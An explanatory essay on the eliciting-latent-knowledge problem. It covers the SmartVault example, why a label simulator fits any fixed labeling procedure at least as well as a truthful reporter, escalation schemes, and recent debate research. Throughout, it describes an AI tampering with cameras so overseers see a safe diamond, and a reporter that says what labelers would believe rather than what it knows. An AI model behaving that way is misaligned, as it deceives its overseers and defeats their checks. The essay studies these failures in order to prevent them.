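# Why every fixed labeling procedure can be simulated, and whether better labels help

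## A model that predicts, a reporter that answers, and the labels that train it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. A model that has learned to predict the world well may carry information that its users cannot see, and the problem is how to train it to give that information truthfully when asked. Engineers usually train a model to answer questions by giving it examples with labels, meaning answers that people or some other process supplied. The model may learn to report the truth, or it may learn to predict what the labeling process will say. Wherever the labels are correct, both produce the same answers, so nobody can tell from those answers which one the model has learned.

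The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, set out the problem in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper's main example is an imaginary vault, which most later writing on the subject also uses.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators (devices that move, lock or switch things), which in the right combination can stop even a very skilled thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

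That system is built around a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and engineers train another model to imitate their judgments. A search then runs through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast footage scores well.

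This works without anyone having to understand the actions, which is both the appeal of the design and its flaw. Some action sequences keep the diamond where it is. Others replace it with a fake or interfere with the camera, and produce footage that looks equally good. This second kind of action is called tampering, and it makes the sensors show a good outcome whatever has happened. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an explanation for general readers, gives a simple example in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and leaves with the stone. The search can favor tampering like this because it selects for footage that scores well, whether or not the diamond is still there.

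The camera keeps showing the diamond after the thief has taken it. A predictor that modeled the camera as working normally would wrongly forecast an empty pedestal from the moment the thief lifted the stone. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor has to register somehow in its internal computation that the picture no longer comes from the room. This is the sense in which Christiano and colleagues write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering (the quotation marks are theirs). Anybody can understand what it means for a camera to show something other than what is in front of it, even if the method of tampering is far too complicated to follow.

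ARC does not object to installing more cameras but does not want to depend on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from his own security system is already in a bad position. If the predictor has the information, it would be better to ask for it.

### Training the reporter

The predictor outputs video, so it needs an extra part to answer questions, which ARC calls the reporter. The reporter is a second output branch, or "head", on the same network. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, and uses the result to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

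The reporter needs training examples, but nobody has reliable answers to the most important questions, which concern situations where people cannot tell what happened. So the engineers begin with easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow its plans from start to finish. The AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices. People label these cases confidently, and the engineers train the reporter to match the labels. They hope it will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI takes over with plans that are harder to follow.

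Christiano and colleagues call that hope plausible at first sight, since the predictor has to build an understanding of the situation anyway, and putting that understanding into human language may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer. They ask whether anything guarantees that the reporter will answer this way.

### Two networks and two reporters

To look for a failure, ARC used a simple model of what happens inside the predictor, a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and the net specifies probabilities for each variable given the values of the variables that point to it. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another might be the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor takes the early footage and the actions as given, computes probabilities for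 everything else, and reads off the later footage.

The people who write the labels are also assumed to use a Bayes net, with different variables. A labeler sees the early footage, the actions and the later footage, infers the probable state of the variables in her net, and answers each question from the variables it concerns.

With two nets on the table, there are two quite different ways for a reporter to get the easy questions right.

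The first is the direct translator, which answers with what the predictor's internal state implies is true. Suppose the labeler's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond, checks which of the labeler's values fits its location, and answers accordingly.

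The second is the label simulator, which answers with the label that the labeling procedure would produce. It takes from the predictor only what a labeler would see, the footage and the actions, and then works out what the labeler would conclude. ARC calls it the "human simulator" because people do the labeling in the vault story. The term "label simulator" also covers labels from panels, instruments or other AI systems.

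Let *b* be the early footage, *a* the actions, *v* the later footage, *q* the question and *z* the predictor's internal state. The labels come from some function *L*(*b*, *a*, *v*, *q*). The direct translator computes an answer *T*(*z*, *q*) from the internal state. The label simulator obtains *v* from *z*, discards the rest of *z*, and computes *L*(*b*, *a*, *v*, *q*). Information in *z* that leaves no trace a labeler would recognize in the footage or the actions can therefore change the direct translator's answer but not the label simulator's.

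The direct translator and the label simulator agree when, for example, the weak AI leaves a door open and a thief takes the diamond in full view of the camera. The predictor's internal state represents the diamond as being in the thief's bag, so the direct translator answers that it is no longer in the room. The footage shows an empty pedestal, so a person watching would say the diamond is gone, and the label simulator gives the same answer.

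Now suppose the stronger AI chooses the actions. The predicted footage appears to show a robber stopped by the vault, with the diamond safe behind him, but the footage is false and the diamond is gone. The direct translator still answers that the diamond is not in the room, because its answer doesn't depend on the footage. The label simulator answers that the diamond is there, because a person who watched the footage would think so. If the search relies on the label simulator's answer, the owner again has a system that gives high scores to any plan that can fool people.

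Training on the easy cases doesn't favor the truthful reporter over the label simulator. If every label is correct, both give the same answers on every training example, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which of them the training would find. If the labelers make any mistakes, the label simulator reproduces them and fits the data better than the truthful reporter does.

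### Better labels

The obvious response is to get better labels, and much of the dispute over ELK is about how much they can help.

A labeling procedure is the whole process that produces the training answers: the people, the time they have, their instruments, any help from AI, and the rules for reaching one answer. For a school exam, the procedure might consist of teachers, an answer key, ten minutes per paper and a rule for averaging two graders' scores. Changing any of these makes a different procedure. A procedure is fixed if someone specifies it before training the reporter on it. A fixed procedure may still include chance, such as drawing lots to decide which papers get a second grader.

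Escalation means replacing a labeling procedure with a better-informed one. In ARC's first escalation for the vault, one person operates the actuators and tries to fool the others, and the labels come from that operator. Suppose a person who went looking could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan on one of them. An equally clever observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone used them, and wrongly concludes that the camera is fine. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that imitates the observer now loses points.

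A hindsight label is one that somebody gives after seeing later events. A surveyor judging whether a roof is sound, for example, can sign the form in July or wait until after the first winter storms. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a similar case for the vault. After the cameras have shown the diamond in its place, another AI system might help the owner build an x-ray machine, which reveals that the room is empty. A label given after the x-ray would be correct, even though the original footage showed a diamond.

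### Builder and breaker

ARC evaluates ideas like these with a game between two roles, which the same researcher can play in turn. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a test case, which is one way the world and the predictor might be. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training might produce instead. The builder may then object that the case makes no sense, or argue that the training would find the good reporter. If the objection holds, the breaker must look for another case. If it fails, the builder drops the proposal and starts again with a new one.

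The vault story so far is one round of this game. The proposal was to train on easy questions, the test case was the two Bayes nets, and the bad reporter that ended the round was the label simulator.

A single failing case is enough, even an unlikely one, but it must be plausible. Christiano's *My research methodology* counts a story as plausible if it doesn't contradict itself or anything he knows about the real world. Breakers sometimes propose stories that fail this test. In one of Christiano's own, an AI predicted everything, including people, from a detailed low-level simulation of physics. This turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. He then found that an AI that reasons at a lower level than people do, but not at the lowest level, raises the same difficulty without the contradiction.

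ARC has two main reasons for such a strict standard. A method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might fail soon after systems pass that level, perhaps with little warning and little time to find another. It is also quicker to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to find out how it behaves in practice, so ARC can test many ideas with the game in the time one experiment would take. When ARC opened the game to outsiders with a contest in early 2022, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. In *ELK prize results*, ARC sorts the main families of proposals by the counterexamples to them and notes that many entrants had converged on approaches it had already considered.

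Not every wrong answer counts as a win for the breaker. A reporter that gives a wrong answer because the predictor has no idea what happened has not hidden anything. Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to argue for three things:

1. The model understands the question. It would be enough, for instance, that the model can predict how people would answer more or less arbitrary hypothetical questions about what the words mean.
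2. Its answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should concern something concrete that people easily grasp, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the situation should be a central example and not a border case.
3. It knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while its answers deny that the event took place.

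A quick swap of the diamond for a convincing fake meets all three. The predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because the plan puts a fake there, "the diamond is not in the room" is plainly true, and a model that can predict how people use the words "diamond" and "room" has what it needs to answer. The swap may rely on technology that no person could understand, as long as people can understand the outcome. Cotra made this point in the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center post that announced the work.

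The third requirement is the loosest, because ARC has no formal definition of knowledge. The informal signs it offers are that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and that this tracking is part of why the model predicts well. Beyond that, people have to use their judgment. This looseness matters less in the cases above, where it would be odd to deny that the predictor has the information.

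### What a failing case can establish

Christiano and colleagues agree that no real AI system is a tidy Bayes net. But they argue that a training method meant to work for any predictor must also work for one that is a Bayes net, and that nobody has explained why a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train. This is a good argument against any guarantee that a method will work, but it doesn't show that a failure of this kind will occur in a system that someone actually builds.

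In its post on counterexamples, ARC claims "only" that the failures are possible, and says that estimating their probability is "definitely not what I'm doing here." Christiano thinks the kind of failure described in an early version of the camera story is pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, and he does not know if or when it would happen. A string of defeated proposals also does not show that the problem has no solution. When the 2021 work came out, every strategy in it was defeated or in doubt, but Christiano still put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

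*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later essay on the method, warns against reading a breaker's statements as confident predictions. For example, the claim that an AI system trained by reward will learn to seize control of the reward signal means only that the rewards cannot rule such a system out, because feedback that fits the intended lesson also fits a precise model of the process that gives the feedback. The label simulator is the question-answering version of this model.

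One commenter on that essay thought the method encourages the mistake. The commenter argued that someone who keeps treating speculative dangers as settled will reject simple approaches too early and end up working on strange parts of the problem. In the commenter's example, engineers take a model that has learned by imitation and reward it for approaching a diamond. Whether it comes to pursue diamonds or to model its own training depends on details of machine learning that people can study now, so the useful question is which settings lead to which result. The essay's author replied that a builder can make that argument within the game. The rules do allow it, but ARC counts any counterexample, however improbable. A builder who showed that label simulators almost never arise would therefore still lose the round, even though an engineer would learn most of what she wanted to know from that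 result.

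## Why a perfect predictor of the labels always fits them at least as well as the truth

For any labeling procedure and any kind of label, some label simulator fits the labels at least as well as a truthful reporter does. This follows from the usual way of scoring predictions. The idea is older than ARC's work on it.

### The strawberry and the button

An early version of this argument appears in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI system has to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam, and two people teach it what counts as a strawberry. One sets objects on the pedestal, and the other, the judge, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each press is a label. Later the AI will supply its own objects. It might make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the judge,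 or a small robot that runs to the button and presses it. Both would succeed by the only test the training provides, which is whether the button is pressed.

In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky explains that the AI receives only pixels, but its teachers want to tell it about the cause of the pixels. Their labels come from the far end of a long chain of causes. A strawberry grows on a farm, somebody carries it to the pedestal, and the judge sees it, decides what it is, and presses the button. Yudkowsky argues that concepts further down this chain will fit the labels better. The concept "whatever makes the button go down" covers strawberries, which are the usual reason for a press, and every other reason too.

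Suppose the judge slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither what a strawberry is nor what the judge thinks it is explains that label. The most accurate predictor of the labels would therefore assign a higher probability to a press when there is a banana peel on the control-room floor.

The AI can't settle by experiment what the label means, either. If it presses the button itself when the judge sees no strawberry, it gets a positive label, and the result favors the theory that only the button matters. Yudkowsky also imagines a third person who watches for fakes and overrides the label. A capable AI could model that person too, then manipulate or bypass her. Christiano and colleagues say the essay discusses essentially the same counterexample as their own.

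### How much a truthful reporter loses

A standard measure of prediction error makes the argument exact. With only one question, "Is the diamond in the room?", the notation can leave the question out. As before, *z* is the predictor's internal state. *L* now stands for the label itself, the answer the labeling procedure gives in a particular case, rather than the function that produces it.

The reporter can give each possible answer a probability instead of saying yes or no. Its log loss in a case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. The loss is 0.01 if that probability was 99%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.61 if it was 1%.

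Among the training cases in which the predictor is in some state *z*, the fraction to which the procedure gives label *L* is *p*(*L*|*z*), the probability of that label given *z*. A reporter that outputs exactly these probabilities is the perfect label simulator, because no reporter can predict the labels better from *z*.

Let *t*(*L*|*z*) be the probabilities that a truthful reporter gives, one that passes on what *z* implies about the diamond. On average over the training cases, the truthful reporter's loss exceeds the perfect simulator's by

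E[KL(*p*(*L*|*z*) ‖ *t*(*L*|*z*))].

E means an average over the states that come up in training, with each state counted as often as it comes up. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For a single state *z* it is

KL = Σ *p*(ℓ|*z*) ln [*p*(ℓ|*z*) / *t*(ℓ|*z*)],

where the sum runs over the possible labels ℓ.

In state *z*, the label ℓ occurs with probability *p*(ℓ|*z*), so the truthful reporter's average loss is −Σ *p*(ℓ|*z*) ln *t*(ℓ|*z*) and the simulator's is −Σ *p*(ℓ|*z*) ln *p*(ℓ|*z*). Subtracting the simulator's loss from the truthful reporter's gives the KL term in the formula.

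This term is never negative because ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, with equality only when *x* is 1. Substituting *t*/*p* for *x* shows that −KL = Σ *p* ln(*t*/*p*) is at most Σ *p*(*t*/*p* − 1), which is Σ *t* − Σ *p*. The *p* terms add up to 1 and the *t* terms to no more than 1, so KL is at least zero. It equals zero only if *t* and *p* give every label the same probability. The average over all states is therefore zero only if the two reporters agree in every state that comes up in training.

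We can show the inequality without logarithms. The perfect simulator is by definition the best way to turn *z* into a prediction of the label, and telling the truth is one such way. So telling the truth cannot predict the labels better than the simulator does, whether the score is log loss or a simple count of mismatches. With log loss, we can also calculate the exact size of the gap and show that a reporter ties with the simulator only if it gives the same answers.

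Engineers cannot defeat the simulator by making the labels unpredictable. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and hidden the theft with a flawless camera illusion, and the predictor's state reflects this. The engineers draw lots and send an inspector into the vault in a quarter of such cases, so the label is "gone" a quarter of the time and "present" the rest. Neither the simulator nor the truthful reporter can foresee the draw.

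The perfect simulator gives "gone" a probability of 25% and has an average loss of 0.56. A truthful reporter that gives "gone" 99% has an average loss of 3.46. Because of the lottery, no reporter that works from *z* can get below 0.56 here. The truthful reporter's loss is 2.89 above that minimum. The same reasoning covers an instrument whose readings the predictor never sees, because *p*(*L*|*z*) averages over whatever *z* leaves undetermined. The engineers have to fix the procedure in advance only so that there is one *p* to predict.

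### A thousand scenarios

In an example with 1,000 scenarios in the vault, a thief takes the diamond in 100 of them. The camera reveals 60 of the thefts. A week of hindsight reveals 30 more, perhaps because a screen the thief put in front of the camera later tears. An x-ray reveals another 8, and nothing reveals the last 2. The predictor's state registers all 100.

Assume that the hindsight labelers also have the camera footage, that the x-ray labelers have both, that nobody ever reports a theft that did not happen, and that the labelers reason without mistakes. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a related essay, formally defines such a labeler. She works out how probable each state of the world is, using only what she has observed, and bases her answer on those probabilities. The mismatches in the table therefore come from missing evidence and not from carelessness.

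Each entry is the number of scenarios, out of 1,000, in which a reporter's answer differs from the label.

| Labels | Direct translator | Camera simulator | Hindsight simulator | X-ray simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 40 | 0 | 30 | 38 |
| Hindsight | 10 | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| X-ray | 2 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Correct in every case | 0 | 40 | 10 | 2 |

With camera labels, the labelers report 60 thefts and the direct translator reports 100, so the translator disagrees with 40 labels and fits worst of the four. The camera simulator matches every label. A reporter fits worse the more thefts it reports beyond those the camera shows.

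Under hindsight labels, the translator has 10 mismatches and beats the camera simulator, which misses 30 thefts that the labelers now report. Under X-ray labels, the translator also beats the hindsight simulator, with 2 mismatches against 8. Each escalation defeats the simulator of the procedure it replaced. It also shrinks the disagreement set, the cases where the procedure's answer differs from the truth, from 40 to 10 and then to 2. But the result is a regress, because each new procedure has its own simulator with no mismatches, and the translator never does better than that one.

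Two errors in 1,000 would be an excellent record if future scenarios resembled these. That record is less reassuring when a search uses the reporter's answers to choose the vault's plans, because the search could favor whatever kind of plan led to those two thefts.

Leaving out the cases the labelers are unsure of helps where the evidence is mixed, but it doesn't help with the last 2 thefts. On camera, a week later and under x-ray, those thefts look exactly like the 900 scenarios in which the diamond never moved, so the labelers write "present" for all 902 with the same confidence. To drop the 2 they would have to drop the 900 as well, which would leave them with only examples of theft. Christiano and colleagues suggest scoring the reporter only where people are confident, and they accept that the remaining mistakes will be confident ones.

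### When the labels are wrong

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Christiano, 2021), published in the same year as ARC's long paper, contains part of this argument. In its example, a model receives video up to a certain moment and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People who have seen the later events supply the labels. If the model predicts that somebody will blackmail Alice, Christiano wants it to disclose this when asked. The danger is that training instead produces a label simulator, which he calls the "instrumental" model.

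He sees two reasons why training might produce the instrumental model. It may be simpler, since a good enough model of the world already includes the people who write the labels. It also fits all the training data, including the mislabeled examples, because it predicts what those people will write. He writes that if the engineers keep collecting labels that are sometimes wrong and do nothing about the errors, training will end at the instrumental model, however strongly it favored honesty at the start.

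For example, suppose the direct translator and the x-ray simulator both put 99% on their answers. A mismatch then adds about 4.6 more to the loss than a match, so the translator's loss grows by about 9.2 more than the simulator's per 1,000 scenarios. Suppose the engineers also have some reason to penalize the simulator, and add a single penalty of 1,000 to its total loss. After 100,000 scenarios, the translator's loss on the labels is about 919 higher than the simulator's, but with the penalty included, the translator still has the lower total. After 110,000, the gap is about 1,011 and the simulator has the lower total, because the penalty is fixed while the loss from the wrong labels grows with the data.

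Christiano proposed his own escalation. In a "simple" labeling process, a person on the scene reports what is happening. A "complex" one uses camera footage, many people's answers, traces from computer programs and help from machine-learning systems. The engineers assemble a small dataset on which the simple process is right. They then build a larger one by adding cases in which the complex process reveals an error in the simple one, perhaps one for every ten examples in the small set. A model that predicts the simple process gets those added cases wrong, as the camera simulator did with hindsight labels.

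That leaves a model of the complex process. Christiano observes that other ways of carrying out this idea seem to fail because the model learns whatever process generates the data, and nobody can supply examples in which that process goes wrong. His own version relies on several conditions, including that the complex process is harder for a model to represent than the simple one. He calls these conditions "a somewhat-heroic set of assumptions". *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which reports later work with Christiano on the same ideas, identifies many more problems and patches some.

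A commenter asked whether the two processes had to produce exactly the same label or only equivalent ones. Christiano thought they had to match exactly, since any difference that a model could predict would favor the instrumental model. He proposed having people compare pairs of answers, and record a judgment only when one was plainly better, instead of scoring answers against a fixed label.

However, not every wrong label hurts a truthful reporter. In Christiano's example, a person counting the chairs in a room overlooks one that is partly hidden, and so does someone who studies the video afterwards. If the model has not detected the chair either, an honest answer repeats the mistake and is not penalized. The label does damage only when the model has detected the chair and can predict that the labelers will miss it. The same is true of the last 2 thefts. If the predictor had not detected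 them, the direct translator would have answered "present" and matched every x-ray label. Christiano therefore aims for labels with no errors that the model can identify, which is a lower standard than perfect labels.

### When the labels are right

If all the labels are correct, the simulator and the truth fit them equally well. Suppose the engineers keep only the 960 scenarios in which the camera labels are correct, which are the 900 with no theft and the 60 with a theft that anybody can see. The direct translator and the camera simulator then both match every label. The KL term is zero because the two reporters agree in every state that comes up in training. They still disagree about the other 40 scenarios, and the training data provides no evidence about those.

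When both reporters fit the labels equally well, the inductive bias of the training process determines which one it produces. This bias is the tendency to settle on some functions rather than others that fit the same data. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip. The comparison is fair in that the labels don't distinguish between the reporters, but it doesn't mean that each is equally likely. A training process may be strongly biased towards one, and experiments can measure which.

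Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with errors in the labels, as the banana peel suggests, and with the fact that the AI's model includes the people who make the labels. Christiano and colleagues at ARC think there are many promising ways to remove or tolerate label errors, and that the bias of the training process is more likely to be the fundamental obstacle.

They also expect that a method which reliably favored the truth when every label was correct would still do so with some small number of errors. The penalty arithmetic supports this, since a penalty of 1,000 was enough for the first 100,000 scenarios. It also shows why they want to know how many errors the method would tolerate before they decide how good the labels have to be.

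In its later work, ARC also dropped the assumption, made in both Yudkowsky's essay and Christiano's post, that the simulator would use the predictor's knowledge of people. A reporter could build its own model of the labelers, so a method that only stopped it from using the predictor's knowledge might not help.

The simulator is harmless in one case, when the labeling procedure would give the right answer in every case the reporter will ever meet, both during and after training. The probability of each label given *z* is then the same as the probability that the corresponding answer is true given *z*, so the perfect label simulator and the truthful reporter are the same function, and the regress ends. This is the bottom row of the table. If an instrument exposed the last 2 thefts and every later theft, its simulator would give no false answers.

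The condition is much stronger than having correct training labels. The 960 scenarios are correctly labeled, but the camera simulator trained on them misses 40 thefts in the full set.

One reader of Christiano's post doubted that truth and labels differ. The reader argued that any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer, because people set up the whole arrangement and decide what the words mean. If that were right, every labeling procedure would be perfect by definition. Christiano replied that he had no general definition of honesty and did not need one. A model might report that no one entered a data center when someone had entered and altered the surveillance logs to leave no trace. People who checked the logs would wrongly agree with the model.

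The reader replied that "no one" might reasonably mean "no unauthorized person", so a report that looked false could be correct in context. This is a problem for ambiguous questions, but not for the cases of the intruder who altered the logs or the stolen diamond.

### Existing, being computable and being found

The formula proves that a best-fitting label simulator exists, but nobody has proved that a reporter of practical size could compute its answers or that training would find it.

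The probability *p*(*L*|*z*) is well defined however hard it is to calculate. Christiano and colleagues mention a person who writes some text and encrypts it. She knows what she wrote, so she can label the case correctly, but someone just as clever who sees only the encrypted version might need an impossibly long time to recover the text. A function that decrypts the text still exists, and a simulator that used it would match her labels, though no reporter of realistic size could run it. A truthful reporter has no advantage here, because it can't recover the text either unless the predictor has it.

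ARC accepts that perfect inference from a labeler's evidence is out of reach, and its counterexamples use a simulator that does the best inference it can. The formula guarantees nothing about such a simulator. An x-ray simulator that got 3 labels wrong in 1,000 would fit worse than the direct translator, which gets 2 wrong. A real translator would make mistakes of its own, so which one fits better in practice depends on whether simulating the labeler is harder than translating directly, and the formula doesn't account for that difficulty.

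The best predictor of the labels can also change as an AI improves. Yudkowsky considers an AI that understands strawberries during development but comes to understand the judge's psychology only later. Until then, a concept of strawberries may be the best available predictor of whether the judge presses the button. Once the AI can model the judge, a concept that includes the judge's psychology predicts the button better, and tests on the weaker system would not have revealed this in advance.

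Training adjusts the numbers inside a network in many small steps, each of which tends to reduce the loss, and stops at some point where the loss is low. It doesn't compare every possible function of *z* and select the best one. Yudkowsky writes that for a sufficiently advanced AI "the best possible classifier" will always pass through the judge. Christiano and colleagues note that "best possible" could mean the best fit to the training data, the simplest or most natural way to predict the labels, or the rule that would do best if the engineers kept adding data. The formula supports the claim about fit, and it extends to added data as long as the same procedure supplies the labels, but it has no bearing on which rule is simplest or most natural.

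Yudkowsky thought the problem might be solvable in practice. He suggested that an algorithm might detect when its concept of a strawberry starts to include facts about the judge, or might cap the concept's complexity once the AI had learned it well enough. But he worried that the AI might still arrive at the better-fitting concept by relying on properties of the object on the pedestal so complicated that they amounted to a model of the judge's reactions. He proposed testing this in a toy system with simulated judges who make regular mistakes and a labeling button that the AI can reach. New ways to reach the button would appear only after training, to imitate an AI whose abilities are growing.

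## The case that better-informed labelers do not solve the problem

Every fixed labeling procedure has a perfect simulator, but better labelers could still solve the problem. The simulator might be so hard to run that training produces the direct translator instead, or the labelers might know so much that their simulator would make no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues tried three kinds of labeler, each better informed than the last, and for each looked for a bad reporter that a realistic training run might produce. Each one they found depends on an assumption about what people and machines can learn.

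In any single case, the labelers have at least as much evidence as the predictor, since they also see the later footage. But they lack the predictor's knowledge of how the world works and the time to reason from it. All three proposals try to close that gap. Extra sensors and hindsight instead supply new evidence, which raises different questions.

### Labels from the person who planned the tampering

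In ARC's first escalation, the operator labels her own tampering. This defeats the reporter that simulates an observer, but the direct translator still gets most of these cases right.

The new bad reporter simulates a much more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses that a person could think of in the camera's software. The operator made her plan with concepts people already have, so the observer would have understood it if she had explained it. An observer who considered every idea a person could have would therefore discover what she did.

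No reporter could consider every such idea, but this one only has to find the weaknesses that the predictor can detect. Suppose the operator uses weakness 9 to feed false footage to the camera. If the predictor doesn't detect the trick, the direct translator gets the case wrong too. If the predictor does detect it, a reporter with similar computing power can presumably find weakness 9 as well and give the right label. The direct translator does no better than this reporter in either case.

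This argument assumes that whatever the predictor can work out in its own terms, the reporter can also work out in human terms. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a cleverly built dataset on which the direct translator would need much less computation. This matters mainly for methods that penalize a reporter's running time.

The bad reporter causes harm after training. The vault's AI might exploit a fact about transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. No human concept covers the attack, so a reporter limited to human concepts answers that the diamond is safe. This failure requires the predictor to have learned something useful for tampering that people don't know, which is a modest assumption about a system far more capable than they are.

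An obvious objection is that a simulated operator should know about the transistor attack, because the labels came from an operator who always knew what she had done. Christiano and colleagues reply that an operator who didn't know the physics could only have chosen those actions by luck, and would be as surprised by the result as anybody else. They concede that such luck isn't the most likely explanation, but they think a reporter could plausibly generalize this way because nothing in its training resembled the situation. The best explanation might be even worse, for instance that somebody has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now choosing the actions.

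### AI assistants that teach the labelers

If people lack the right concepts, AI systems could help them learn new ones. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants could do much of this work and explain the results.

The assistants might be untrustworthy, and several proposals try to prevent that. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts for AI assistants, who can split them again. Both rely on breaking a task down until a person can evaluate the smallest pieces directly. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that these methods succeed and that the assistants report what they find as honestly as they can. Christiano, who had spent time on the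 obstacles to debate and amplification, thought the most severe difficulties were those that remain even under these assumptions.

With this help, the operator learns about the transistors, plans the attack herself and labels it correctly. A reporter that reasons only with the old human concepts now gets the case wrong.

The next bad reporter uses the improved concepts to do the best inference it can within the best understanding that people and their assistants could reach on the available budget. As far as anyone can tell, all its answers in training are correct. It fails when the vault's AI uses knowledge beyond that understanding.

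For this counterexample, such knowledge must still exist after the assistants have done their work. ARC expects it to because gradient descent and science are different ways of learning. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a network in small steps, makes changes that nobody has to understand, while science, in the sense used here, makes only changes that people understand. ARC sees no reason why the two should acquire the same knowledge equally efficiently. Either could be more efficient for a given kind of knowledge, and the breaker needs only one kind that is useful for tampering and more efficient to learn by gradient descent.

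ARC uses the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes proteins fold into. A model that could also explain, step by step, why a particular protein folds as it does might cost far more to train than a more powerful AlphaFold. Biologists might then understand little about their best models except that the predictions are good.

The assistants can't avoid this problem by using gradient descent themselves, because they would produce another network full of knowledge that nobody understands. People would then need a way to get honest answers out of that network.

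### Why the budget matters

ARC compares every proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", the system that engineers would have trained if they had not cared about honest answers. A solution has to train with a similar amount of computation, run in similar time and predict about as well. Ideally, the extra computation it needs should also grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark needs. If the honest system needed several times as much computation, there would be a strong incentive to build the dangerous one. This competitiveness requirement is meant to remove that incentive.

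Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and the engineers can use only 10 more for honesty. If training assistants who can explain everything the predictor knows takes 300 units, the labelers will learn only part of it, and the bad reporter is the one that simulates these partly taught labelers. If training the assistants takes 8 units, the counterexample fails. The requirement also rules out making the predictor itself use only human concepts if that would worsen its forecasts, because it would no longer match the benchmark.

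With an unlimited budget, labelers could remove ARC's counterexample by studying until they knew everything the predictor knows. They already have its evidence, so they could work out whatever it had worked out, and their simulator would then be as good as the direct translator. But the budget alone wouldn't guarantee this, because people would have to carry out a vast program of assisted research without their mistakes building up, and nobody has shown that debate or amplification would prevent that buildup.

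The requirement also matters less in practice than in ARC's game. Christiano and colleagues describe a common hope that people will at first train only AI systems weak enough to follow with the help of debate, and that those systems will help them reach a safer position. Labelers would then have to keep up with AI systems only for a while.

### Recent work on debate

Assuming that debate works was generous in 2021. In the original version of recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the other chooses one to dispute. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a person to judge. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims so hard that the opponent can't find the false one, even when both know there is one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up in experiments as well as in theory.

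Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then point to a wrong probability and state whether it is too high or too low. If neither can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not much affect the conclusion. The July 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier draft defined stability.

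This result reduces the resources that honest debate requires, but it doesn't answer ARC's worry that explanations may take more resources than labelers have. It covers questions whose answers have a proof that someone could check in limited time by consulting human judgment, and it assumes that judgment is correct. ARC's counterexample concerns knowledge that can't be explained this way within the labelers' resources. An honest prover who knew about the transistor attack would have no argument that the labelers could follow within those limits.

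*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the judge's time may be a smaller obstacle. In the paper's method, one debater writes down the result of every step of a calculation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation built from *s* simple logical operations, the judge has to read at most about log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for roughly a million operations.

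However, the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so it sets no limit on how hard it could be to produce a debater who knows the answer. The judge also has to know in advance what the calculation is supposed to compute. A judge could use this method to confirm that a computer ran the predictor correctly and still not know which of the predictor's millions of numbers, if any, represents the diamond.

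*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to ARC's assumption about gradient descent. Like ARC, Lechner and colleagues think an AI's advantage over people probably lies more in facts about the universe that people haven't learned than in computing power, which is where most theory of debate places it. They also use AlphaFold as their example. If a system seems to solve problems that are intractable in general, it has probably learned something about the particular cases that nature produces. This is an argument from complexity theory, not a measurement.

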